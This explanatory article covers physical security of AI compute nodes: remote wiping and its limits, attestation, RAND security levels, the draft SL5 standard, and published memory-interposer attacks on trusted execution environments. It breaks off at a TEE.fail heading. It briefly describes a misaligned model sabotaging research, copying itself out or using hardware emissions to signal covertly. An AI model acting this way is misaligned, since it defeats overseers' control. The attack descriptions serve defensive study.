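# Physical security of AI compute nodes and the remote wiping of compromised hardware

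## What an AI compute node is and how it is protected and wiped

Physical security of AI compute nodes means protecting the servers that train and run AI models from people who can physically reach them. A compute node is one server in a cluster, made up of a host computer and its accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do most of an AI model's arithmetic. Physical security also covers the machines that staff use to administer, monitor and shut down the nodes. Most computer security measures, such as passwords and firewalls, are meant to stop attackers who come in over a network. Many software protections can't stop someone at the server from pulling out a drive, plugging in a device, swapping a circuit board or cutting the power.

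An operator who suspects that an intruder has reached a node may order a remote wipe, a command sent over a network to erase the machine's data and software. The weakness of this method is that the possibly compromised node has to carry out the command.

### The parts of a node

The DGX B200, a server NVIDIA sells for AI work, is a typical AI compute node. NVIDIA lists its hardware as eight B200 GPUs with 1,440 GB of memory in total, two host processors with 56 cores each, and 2 TB of main memory. The host processors run the operating system, fetch data and send work to the GPUs.

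The most valuable thing in the machine is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on protecting AI data centres, said that weights tend to be stored in data centres, though some are still on researchers' laptops (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). While a model runs, its weights have to be in the accelerators' memory. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 1,000 GB, so a single DGX B200 can hold a full copy.

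The node has ten solid-state drives. Two mirrored drives hold the operating system, and the other eight form a 30 TB cache where operators can keep local copies of weights and training data. NVIDIA describes the cache drives, but not the system drives, as self-encrypting, meaning that each drive encrypts everything it stores with a key kept inside the drive. This protects a stolen drive only if the owner has also locked that key. Eight network cards link the accelerators to other nodes, and two more, both BlueField-3 cards, connect the server to storage and management. Each BlueField-3 is itself a small computer with its own processor and storage.

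Another small computer on the server's board, the baseboard management controller (BMC), lets staff turn the machine on and off, reinstall its software and update it remotely. It works whether or not the host is running. If fewer than three of the DGX B200's six power supplies work, the host cannot boot, but the BMC stays available.

A compute node also has firmware, the low-level software that runs before and beneath the operating system and is stored on chips outside the main disks. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* has separate entries for the management controller, the BIOS (the code that starts the host), the drives, the power supplies, several switches and the GPU tray, among others. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, an accelerator server from 2021, has more than thirty entries for parts that keep their contents without power,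 even though it leaves out the GPUs. Most of these parts hold only code or settings. One exception is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores encryption keys. Another is an 8 GB flash chip on the storage controller. The controller copies cached drive data to this chip when the power fails, so a piece of a weights file could in principle end up there.

| Part | What it may hold | Keeps it without power |
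|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Weights in use, data the model is processing | No |
| Main memory | Weights during loading, running programs, keys in use | No |
| System drives | Operating system, logs, saved credentials | Yes |
| Cache drives | Copies of weights and training data | Yes |
| TPM | Encryption keys | Yes |
| BIOS chip | Code that starts the host | Yes |
| Management controller's flash | Its own software, settings, logs and accounts | Yes |
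| Chips in accelerators, network cards, drives and power supplies | Firmware | Yes |

### Command hardware

Command hardware means the administrators' workstations, control servers and key stores that staff use to administer, monitor, shut down or wipe nodes. It can be ordinary equipment. In Cisco's setup guide for one of its rack servers, the administrator opens the management controller's web page from a workstation and signs in. From that page, the administrator can view the server's screen, use its keyboard, attach a virtual disk and switch the server on or off.

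A site with 40,000 accelerators, eight to a node, has 5,000 nodes, too many to administer one by one. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a reference design for clusters of DGX servers in which one software package manages the whole deployment. An attacker who takes over a single node gets only what is on that node, but one who takes over the workstation of someone with full rights over the management software can reinstall, shut down or wipe all 5,000 with commands that look legitimate. An administrator's unlocked office laptop may therefore be a better target than a physically secured rack.

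One remedy is to require two people to authorize dangerous commands. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for this, especially for operations that involve protected models or their keys. It is a draft standard for the highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined for AI systems. It calls for cryptography or approval software to enforce the rule, so that one stolen credential is not enough to issue such a command.

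### Four ways in which physical access does harm

Theft of the weights is the danger most people think of first. A DGX B200 weighs up to 142 kg, so carrying off a whole node takes planning, but a cache drive fits in a coat pocket. NVIDIA spreads data across all eight cache drives, so one drive holds only pieces of a large file. An intruder may also copy the weights from the running machine without removing any hardware. Thiergart argues that weight theft is worse than ordinary industrial espionage because a thief can strip out the safety training that the developer added before release, and the developer loses all say over who uses the model and for what.

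Tampering means changing the weights, or the code around them, in place. The intruder might alter the training data, the operating system or the firmware. Thiergart points out that covert sabotage can be very hard to detect if its effect is gradual. The model underperforms, and the developer wastes time and computing power without knowing why.

An intruder can also disable monitoring or shutdown. Staff watch and stop nodes over the network, so unplugging a few cables leaves a node that still has power but can't receive commands, including a command to wipe itself. This helps a thief, who wants the machine out of reach before anyone reacts. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a distinct form of insider threat. Staff would use the command hardware to try to stop such a model, and damage to that hardware would prevent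 them.

Destroying the hardware takes the least skill. If copies of the weights exist elsewhere, the owner mainly loses equipment and time. Thiergart thinks the lost time could be decisive if AI systems were doing most AI research and rival developers were nearly tied, but says nobody knows whether the critical delay would be days, weeks or months.

A remote wipe can limit theft and may undo some tampering, but it does little against an intruder who has already disconnected the node. Anyone who controls the command hardware can also wipe healthy nodes, so making wipes faster and easier also makes sabotage faster and easier.

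### Trusted execution environments, attestation and roots of trust

A trusted execution environment (TEE), which vendors also sell as confidential computing, is a processor feature that encrypts and isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine. The operating system can start and stop the program, but neither it nor an administrator can read the data the program is working on. For AI, the protection must extend to the accelerators, which hold the model's weights while it runs. Thiergart and colleagues note that in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, memory isolation and code verification still depend on a TEE in the host processor. They also note that the threat models behind commercial products exclude physical attacks. Vendors designed the feature to protect against hostile software and administrators, and do not promise that it will stop someone who can tamper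 with the hardware. The draft standard calls for accelerators that can block the host's access on their own and that decrypt data only inside the chip.

Attestation is a signed statement from a machine's hardware about what the machine is and what software it runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines common terms for it. The machine being examined, called the attester, produces evidence in the form of signed measurements of its software. A separate verifier compares the evidence with reference values and issues a result. A relying party uses the result to decide, for instance, whether to admit the machine to a network. In one of the document's examples, an AI model is stored on a device in encrypted form, and the manufacturer's server releases the decryption key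 only after the device has passed attestation.

A root of trust is a component that must work correctly for any other check on the machine to be reliable. Birkholz and colleagues explain why one is needed, using the example of a machine that starts in three layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and then runs it, and the bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system. Nothing measures the read-only code itself, so the verifier has to trust whoever made it. If an attacker can alter that bottom layer or extract its signing key, no statement that depends on it can be trusted, even if the signatures appear valid. Designers therefore try to make the bottom layer impossible to change. The DGX B200 has separate root-of-trust firmware for its management controller, its BIOS and its GPU tray.

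### A suspect node

Suppose an operator runs a cluster of DGX B200s, and the door log shows that a contractor spent twenty minutes alone beside one of them. The operator is in another city and decides to wipe the node.

NVIDIA's *Security*, a chapter of the server's manual, has a procedure for permanently deleting data. The operator starts the node from an installation image, which can happen remotely, opens a rescue environment, lists the drives and sends each one a secure-erase command. If all goes well, this clears ten drives with about 35 TB between them. It covers nothing else, and several places remain where data or code may sit:

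- Accelerator memory and main memory may still hold weights and keys until the node loses power, so the operator has to cut the power as well as restart.
- The TPM still holds its keys, and the operator has to clear it separately.
- The BIOS chips still hold their code and settings. For another of its servers, the PowerEdge XR12, Dell states that no utility can clear the chip with the BIOS settings, and that the server does not function without it.
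- The management controller's flash still holds the controller's software. On the XR12 the user can delete logs and user data from one of these chips but cannot clear it completely.
- The BlueField-3 cards have storage of their own, which an erase of the server's drives does not touch.
- The accelerators, switches, drives and power supplies keep their firmware. The operator can overwrite much of it with fresh copies. NVIDIA puts a full update from the previous version at up to 85 minutes for the host side and about 11 for the GPU tray.
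- Some small chips are out of reach over any network. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* lists a logic chip on a power board that only a hardware programmer can erase. Supermicro marks it as holding no user data, so the worry there is hidden code and not leftover weights.

Erasing the drives and cutting the power is mostly enough to remove the weights from a node. These steps may do very little against malicious code, because code in firmware can have persistence, the ability to survive a restart, a reinstallation or a wipe. Wiping the node also does not affect any copies of the weights the contractor has already made.

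The larger problem is that every component involved in a remote wipe, apart from the operator's workstation and the network, is part of the suspect machine. The workstation sends the order to the node's management controller, which restarts the host and presents the installation image to it. The BIOS loads the image, the host passes the erase command to the drives, and the drives' own firmware does the erasing and returns a completion code. The operator watches this on a remote screen that the management controller transmits.

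A remote wipe works on a node that a contractor only looked at. But if the contractor replaced the management controller's software with a version that shows the expected screens, sends back the expected codes and leaves the drives alone, an operator in another city sees the same thing as in a successful wipe.

NVIDIA security researchers examined management controller firmware in common use across the industry, found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits (NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*). Once they controlled the management controller, they got into the host's operating system without a password and rewrote startup settings in the host's firmware. An attacker who takes over the controller can therefore take over the host too. The firmware's maker has since been able to patch the flaws, so these findings are not evidence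 that any given server is vulnerable today.

Reinstalling the firmware over the network may not fix a compromised management controller, because that controller often does the reinstalling. Supermicro describes a design in which the management controller checks the signatures on all updates to its own firmware, the BIOS and certain logic chips before installing them. This stops an outsider from loading forged firmware if the controller is sound. If the controller may be compromised, the operator is relying on it to check its own replacement firmware.

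Attestation helps more, since the signature can come from a root of trust that the controller cannot alter. It could show the operator that the node started with approved firmware, but not that a drive is blank, which is what the operator asked. It also covers only the parts that were measured, and it relies on hardware that the contractor had twenty minutes to work on.

Someone on site can avoid most of these difficulties by removing the drives and replacing the suspect boards. Part of this is easier on the newer NVIDIA DGX B300, where the management controller sits on a replaceable module. To replace it, the operator needs a trustworthy person at the rack and a spare module that nobody has tampered with.

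## What threat assessments and security standards say about physical access

An operator who can't fully trust a remote wipe has a strong reason to keep strangers away from the rack. The protection needed depends on who is trying to get in. The usual starting point is a RAND (2024) study of how to prevent theft of model weights, and the draft SL5 standard takes its scale of security levels from that study.

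The study covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights and leaves out sabotage and loss of service, so it addresses one of the four harms described in the previous section. Many of its protections would also hinder a saboteur, but its ratings don't measure how often a saboteur would succeed.

### How the ratings came about

The researchers interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six came from national security work in government and six from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

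The researchers worked with these experts to sort attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC). OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professionals who go after easy targets. OC3 includes crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the routine operations of leading state hacking groups, and OC5 covers the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against the class with the same number, so a system at SL3 should stop OC3 attackers.

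The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways someone could get at the weights. They included a vector if they found evidence that it had been used successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts told them about cases that never became public.

The experts scored the attack routes for each class of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility). Each score estimates how likely one operation by the most capable attacker in the class is to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. If a route consists of defeating a particular defence, the score assumes that the company has it. The researchers collected initial estimates, showed the experts the provisional scores, took corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate in person. They rejected any claim that recorded cases contradicted.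 They then placed each security measure in the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scored above 1 on the route that the measure blocks.

These ratings are structured judgements, and nobody measured how often such attacks succeed. Most experts commented on a minority of the routes, and the researchers encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical access. Across all routes, they agreed less about states than about amateurs and criminals. The ratings are therefore least reliable for physical attacks by states, where they matter most for the top security levels.

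RAND warns that the scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of known cases would understate the danger. That may well be true, but outsiders can't verify it.

The study cites one count, in which almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 data breaches made public by US government bodies involved some physical element. The source of the count may define "physical" differently from the study, and the count covers organisations of every kind, not AI data centres specifically.

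### Seven physical routes

An intruder who gets in once can leave behind a device that works later, such as one that records an administrator's password the next time it is typed. Encrypting the weights does not prevent this, because the intruder can wait for someone who is allowed to decrypt them. At the time of the study, a USB drive that types its own commands cost $80, and a USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control cost $180. Both work on administrators' workstations as well as on servers, so the room where the administrators sit needs guarding too.

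Burglary is riskier than hacking because attackers are more likely to be caught and often face heavier penalties. But if a site is easy to enter, a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals to break in, at almost no risk to itself.

| Route | What the attacker does | Who could do it, as RAND describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access | Reaches a server or workstation by breaking in, by impersonating someone or through a real cleaning or maintenance job; or recovers discarded drives | Often any attacker, unless the site has exceptional protection |
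| Planted portable devices | Leaves USB sticks or similar devices where staff will find them and plug them in | Fairly easy for anyone, unless policy or settings block unknown devices |
| Devices in other places | Gets at a laptop or phone in a home, hotel or airport | Thieves can take a laptop; states often get access at borders, and capable attackers in hotel rooms |
| Evading access controls | Exploits flaws in electronic locks, cameras or alarms | Anyone who finds a flaw; researchers have repeatedly found them in hotel locks |
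| Penetrating hardware protections | Drills into, probes, freezes or disturbs a chip built to keep secrets | Probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale, including skilled states |
| Armed break-in | Sends trained agents who may drug guards or use violence | Attackers who can pay for training and accept a high risk that investigators trace them |
| Military takeover | Seizes the site by force | States and exceptionally large criminal organisations |

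The experts rated eight of the 38 routes as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company worried about states therefore has to close some routes that a company planning only for criminals can ignore. The judgement that attacks on protected hardware need a large organisation dates from 2024 and can be checked against the interposer attacks in the next section.

The last route is a military attack, which no commercial data centre can keep out. The best its owner can do is destroy the weights before soldiers reach them, which again depends on a working wipe. According to the study, such an attack would be enormously costly and would provoke retaliation. The study mostly assumes a foreign state that wants to stay hidden, and warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

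### What each level asks for on site

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Weights mainly in cloud data centres that have security guards |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Guards, entry for authorized people only, restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for unauthorized devices, tests of physical entry |
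| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state groups | More guards and electronic security, a meticulous log of all access, no devices near the servers, protection against eavesdropping |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Still more guarding, supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections, most communication disabled in hardware |

On-site security changes most at SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A guard at the gate can't stop an employee with a valid badge or find a device planted earlier, so SL3 adds sweeps for planted devices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and a requirement that more than one person approve sensitive operations on the weights.

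At SL4, the defender stops relying on software and general-purpose hardware for critical protections. The study calls for confidential computing for weights in use, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, no one, however senior, should be near the weights unobserved. SL5 also includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out backup ways to recover a lost key. This is inconvenient in daily work but useful for a cryptographic erase, since destroying a key achieves little if a recovery service can restore it.

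SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. Extra strength in one area doesn't make up for a weakness in another, so excellent software protection does not compensate for an unsecured door.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamental questions about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The measures likely to do the most harm to productivity and workplace culture were the most controversial. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and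 that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

### Later work on the same scale

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, applies the approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It uses the same five classes of attacker, identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five new levels for protecting insights, which build on the levels for weights.

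Weights are bulky, but an insight can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so the offices where researchers talk need protection as well as the server hall. The participants rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats, especially those that exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for all five classes. At the top two levels, the researchers expect companies to need isolated facilities with shielding, vetting to government standards, and limits on their own researchers' travel and communication. A company may choose different levels for each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

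Another extension, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), sets out a design for an SL5 site that it says developers can build now with proven technology. The design only protects and runs models that have already been trained, so it does not reverse the 2024 verdict. It splits the system into strictly separated parts, links them with data diodes (connections that let data pass in one direction only) and relies on mathematical proofs that the critical parts behave as specified.

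The paper acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most uses. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and calls for work to start on detailed designs and prototypes. The design is still a plan, without test results from a working site.

Such a site would also be hard to wipe remotely, because an outbound-only link can't carry an erase command in, and an inbound-only link can't send back confirmation that the wipe worked.

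### The SL5 draft standard

In the SL5 Task Force's draft of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues cover more than the 2024 study did. They want to protect weights, research software, inputs and outputs, and to guard against tampering and loss of service as well as theft. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so this first version concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

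They assume an attacker about as capable as 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker also has state infrastructure and access that the state has developed over decades. The main case is a company close to automating AI research, because a model that can do such research would be worth this much effort to a rival state.

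Everything with a network path to protected material has to be inside a Red Zone, a physically hardened area built to the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive information. The rule also applies to offices, so an administrator could not manage the protected network from a laptop at home. This solves much of the command-hardware problem but is somewhat inconvenient.

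The walls, floor and ceiling must form one unbroken barrier so that an intruder can't get in over a partition or through a duct. Soundproofing stops people outside from listening in. Builders leave out windows unless safety codes require them. Fences and building checks further out are meant to catch an intruder before they reach the Red Zone.

At each entrance, people pass through a small space between two interlocking doors. The space has sensors and requires more than one form of identification. The doors prevent tailgating, where someone slips in behind an authorized person, and make it harder to use a borrowed badge.

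Inside, at least two authorized people must be present at all times, a rule called two-person integrity, to stop one bribed, blackmailed or angry employee from acting unobserved. An attacker would have to recruit both people or distract one. Everyone without the highest internal clearance, including vendors, needs a continuous escort who holds it, and staff log everything the visitor does. The contractor in the earlier example would never have had twenty minutes alone with a server. But a large cluster constantly needs repairs, and each outside technician would occupy one of the company's most carefully vetted people.

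Shielding protects against attackers who eavesdrop from outside. Electronics give off radio signals and leave traces in the power supply, and someone nearby can sometimes extract information from them. RAND reports that many experts think it infeasible to steal a full set of weights this way, because the leak is far too slow for so much data. A decryption key is small enough to steal this way, and the study cites researchers who extracted keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000.

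Thiergart and colleagues want radio shielding and filtered power for the whole Red Zone. They also want the systems that process protected models to sit in shielded racks rated at 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in signal power. They would ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. One reason they give for the racks is that an advanced AI model might vary its own hardware's emissions to communicate covertly.

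Sensors cover the entrances and the space inside. Guards must respond within 5 minutes where protected material lies in the open, and within 15 minutes where it is in approved locked containers and the room is empty. A running server can't go in a safe, so the five-minute limit seems to apply to a server hall, though the draft doesn't settle this. An alarm shortens the time an intruder has and may deter some people. Five minutes is probably still long enough to pull out a drive, so the outer fences also matter.

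The last of these controls, dual authorization, applies to commands. The draft requires two people to approve, and for operations on weights one of them must hold the highest clearance, so a dishonest administrator can't release or destroy a model alone. Companies may also rotate the pairs to make collusion harder. The US government's catalogue of security controls, on which the draft builds, tells organisations to weigh the risk of dual authorization where public safety needs an immediate response. An urgent wipe poses a similar problem, since a thief can get further away while the operator looks for a second approver.

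The draft also puts a hardware cap on how much data can leave the area that holds the weights. It doesn't set a figure, but at one megabyte a second, a 1,000 GB model would take about twelve days to copy out. Larger transfers have to be made on encrypted drives. This restricts theft over the network but adds a physical risk, because somebody has to carry the drives between buildings and protect them on the way.

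### Vetting, and what the draft leaves unsolved

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels according to how close their work brings them to protected models. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's. For the top two levels, the company also interviews applicants and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Staff at the highest level also accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

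The task force describes this as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, and admits that it may not be close enough. A company can use only the sources legally available to private employers. The task force suggests classified contracts, information sharing with the government or new legislation as ways around this limit. It doesn't know how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard, or how much employee monitoring California and Illinois law would allow. These gaps are serious because both the two-person rule and the escorts depend on the people at the highest level being trustworthy.

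Commercial chips are another weak point, because their makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. The draft calls for manufacturers to build tamper protection into the whole area where an accelerator handles unencrypted data. The task force isn't sure that suitable accelerators will arrive in time. Until they do, walls and guards have to provide the missing protection.

The draft counts misaligned AI models as insiders but has no measures specific to them. According to the draft, defences against states should cover much of the same ground, and later versions are meant to add more. The cap on outgoing data and the ban on unsigned code near the weights would restrain a model that tried to copy itself out, but escorts and double doors wouldn't, because they control the movement of people and the model is already inside.

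The task force also hasn't decided whether the area holding weights needs its own rack, room or building, or how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that Red Zones share with each other. The company's own security chief or site manager would certify the facility. The task force asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, and the doubt seems justified, since the certifier would work for the company that needs the certificate.

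The draft is the same kind of evidence as the 2024 study. It is based on about nine months of workshops and research with people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators, and it reports no tests of the controls it recommends. The building rules have some weight because they come from long government practice, but the government wrote them for rooms with people and documents. The task force thinks AI data centres may need their own version.

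### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

When a laboratory keeps its weights in a cloud provider's data centre, the provider's employees, rather than the laboratory's, usually control the doors and replace failed parts. People disagree about whether this is compatible with the laboratory's security promises.

AI laboratories make their security promises in voluntary policies that tie a model's capabilities to the protection it needs. RAND observed in 2024 that these policies often define their levels by the kind of attacker a model should withstand, without concrete plans for the security measures. A laboratory's promise to withstand insiders or corporate spies is much weaker if those terms exclude the compute provider's employees.

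There is a good case that SL3's requirements extend to the company that houses a laboratory's servers. SL3 has to stop both insiders and industrial espionage. The 2024 study lists vendors with access to sensitive data or systems as a separate attack route, and at SL3 it calls for supply chain security to match the organisation's own. A technician who can open the rack has an insider's opportunities, even if another company employs them. Some cloud companies also build competing models, which gives them a motive. On this view, the hosting company's security limits how secure the laboratory can be.

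A laboratory's defenders can cite the same study in reply. At SL2, keeping the weights in a standard cloud provider's data centre satisfies its physical requirement, and its example of an insider threat at SL3 is a company employee. Providers have guards and access rules, and a laboratory can require them by contract to meet the laboratory's standards. Reaching a rack also does not necessarily let someone read the weights on it if the drives are encrypted and a trusted execution environment protects the memory.

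The reply works for SL2, which excludes insiders. It is much weaker at SL3, because the listed measures don't exempt a provider's staff, and its point about trusted execution environments is undermined by the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks. Whether a given laboratory has broken its commitment still depends on how its policy defines the attacker, and on contracts and controls that outsiders can't see. The SL5 draft would leave little to dispute, because a provider's technician without the highest clearance could not enter a Red Zone without an escort.

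### Gaps in existing standards

General security standards don't settle how much security is enough. RAND points out that these frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own requirements. That makes them easier to adapt, but two companies can follow the same framework and reach very different ideas of what is enough. Thiergart and colleagues built on the US government's control catalogue and found that it has no direct equivalent of their requirements for constructing the building.

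Policy groups have started to look for the gaps more systematically. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from a US think tank, treats data centres for training frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. It counts capable states and sophisticated insiders among the attackers, and a standard written with ordinary burglars in mind would be inadequate against them. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which also analyses threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations.

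*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends that forthcoming US federal rules on reporting cyber incidents cover the relevant AI data centres. If they do not, it proposes a voluntary arrangement for sharing intelligence, with reporting duties in federal contracts. It also recommends that the Department of Commerce map where the centres' components come from and discourage buying them from China. The origin of a part matters for physical security because a supplier can tamper with the part before it reaches a guarded building.

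The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends setting federal baselines for physical security and cybersecurity and designating AI data centres as the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector. That designation would not be enough to protect them against foreign states, though. RAND concludes that the existing requirements and resources for critical infrastructure sectors don't reliably keep foreign states out, citing the US intelligence community's 2023 assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States.

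## Laboratory attacks on servers by someone with physical access

An AI laboratory that keeps its model weights in another company's data centre can use trusted execution environments to guard against the provider's technicians. These environments are meant to keep a model unreadable even to someone with physical access to the server. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on this protection: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker taps the connection between a server's processor and its main memory. The researchers worked in laboratories on machines they controlled, so their results are good evidence of what an intruder could do with enough time alone with a server, but not of how often one would succeed in a guarded building.

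### Memory and cables before encryption

Main memory loses its contents gradually after the power goes off. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman and colleagues, 2008) showed how attackers can exploit this with what it called cold-boot attacks. Ordinary memory modules kept their data for several seconds at room temperature. When the researchers chilled the modules with an upside-down can of compressed air, fewer than 1% of bits had decayed after ten minutes without power. They restarted machines with their own software, or moved the modules to another computer, and recovered the keys of several common disk-encryption programs.

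This slightly weakens the advice to cut a suspect node's power. Main memory still loses its contents soon after an operator cuts the power remotely, unless someone at the rack gets to it first. That person would probably look for keys rather than weights, because a key is a few dozen bytes long, while the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes spread over many modules. The memory of a data-centre accelerator is also harder to remove, because the manufacturer builds it into the same package as the chip.

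An attacker can also record the traffic between the host processor and the accelerators. In *Hermes Attack* (2021), Zhu and colleagues did this on the PCIe bus, the standard connection between a computer and its graphics cards, while the host ran neural networks on an NVIDIA GPU. The traffic was unencrypted, and the hard part was working out NVIDIA's undocumented formats. Once they had done that, they reconstructed the networks completely, including the weights. They tested three consumer graphics cards and image-recognition networks that are tiny by today's standards. The principle should carry over to large models, because the weights normally have to cross the same kind of link when the node loads them.

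Processor makers began to encrypt memory, but an early version left the memory addresses unencrypted. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, watched the wires between a processor and its memory while a protected program ran. They couldn't read the data, but they could see which locations the program used and in what order. For many programs, that pattern reveals a lot. A request appears on the wires only when the data isn't already in the processor's cache, its small internal memory, so they also had to deal with the cache.

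The equipment for laboratory attacks on servers seemed to be beyond the reach of amateurs. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues trace an estimate of around $170,000 for this equipment to a 2019 study. They also found that companies relying on trusted execution environments often dismissed physical attacks as requiring carefully controlled laboratories and expensive equipment.

### Why equal data looks equal on the wire

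A modern server processor keeps data unencrypted inside the chip and encrypts it before sending it to memory. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's trusted execution environment, the memory controllers do the encryption because encrypting every access to the cache would be too slow. Each protected virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a server with others) has its own key.

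The controller mixes the data's physical address into the encryption, so the same data looks different at two different addresses. It does not mix in anything that changes over time. In symbols:

C = E(K, A, P)

Here P is a 16-byte block of data, A is its address, K is the key and C is the ciphertext, the encrypted data sent to the memory module. Writing the same P to the same A under the same K always produces the same C, so the encryption is deterministic.

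Suppose a program keeps a setting at a fixed address, and the setting is always either "allow" or "refuse". Someone watching the wires sees one of two meaningless patterns. Once they learn from another clue which pattern means "allow", they can read the setting from then on without the key. With more possible values, they need a larger dictionary of patterns and meanings.

A dictionary is useless for data that could be anything, because a 16-byte block has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to list. But cryptographic programs process a secret key in small pieces that each have only a few possible values, so an observer can often recover the key, which usually gives access to everything else.

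Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness because it mixed in a value that changed with every write, so repeated data never looked the same when encrypted. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, says Intel discontinued that design partly because of performance. Chuang and colleagues describe the newer encryption as a step back that Intel took to raise the memory it could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB. The server version also dropped the checks that detected whether someone had altered the encrypted data or put back an old copy.

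AMD knew that host software could also collect ciphertext, without anyone opening the case. Its newest processors offer "ciphertext hiding", which stops that software from reading a protected virtual machine's encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone from reading ciphertext off the wires outside the chip. Customers can refuse to run without the feature and can check in the attestation report that it is on.

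### WireTap and Battering RAM

WireTap and Battering RAM both attack servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. Both use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

The WireTap interposer passively records encrypted memory traffic. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a dictionary from this traffic to attack SGX, Intel's feature for isolating part of a program in a protected area called an enclave. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they used second-hand electronics, slowed the memory traffic enough to record it, and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

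Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM interposer, a small circuit board that changes the signals between processor and memory so that two different addresses lead to the same physical location. The processor protects only one of these addresses, so an attacker can reach the same memory through the other. Against SGX, this gave the researchers what Intel calls arbitrary read and write access to protected memory.

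The team published an earlier attack of this kind, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, such as having the processor check for duplicate addresses when the server starts. Battering RAM gets past that check because the interposer can behave normally during startup and misdirect addresses later.

KU Leuven says the module costs less than 50 euros and suggests that maintenance staff or a state surveillance programme could install one. The university also says an attacker could do this "without leaving any trace". That may be true of the server's logs, but the board is visible while it is in the slot. Routine sweeps for unauthorized devices, which RAND asks for from SL3 upwards, could find it if the inspectors open the servers.

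| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | Second-hand electronics | Attestation key of an Intel server |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under 50 euros | Access to protected memory on Intel servers; also works against AMD |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys of fully updated Intel servers; signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

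### How TEE.fail works

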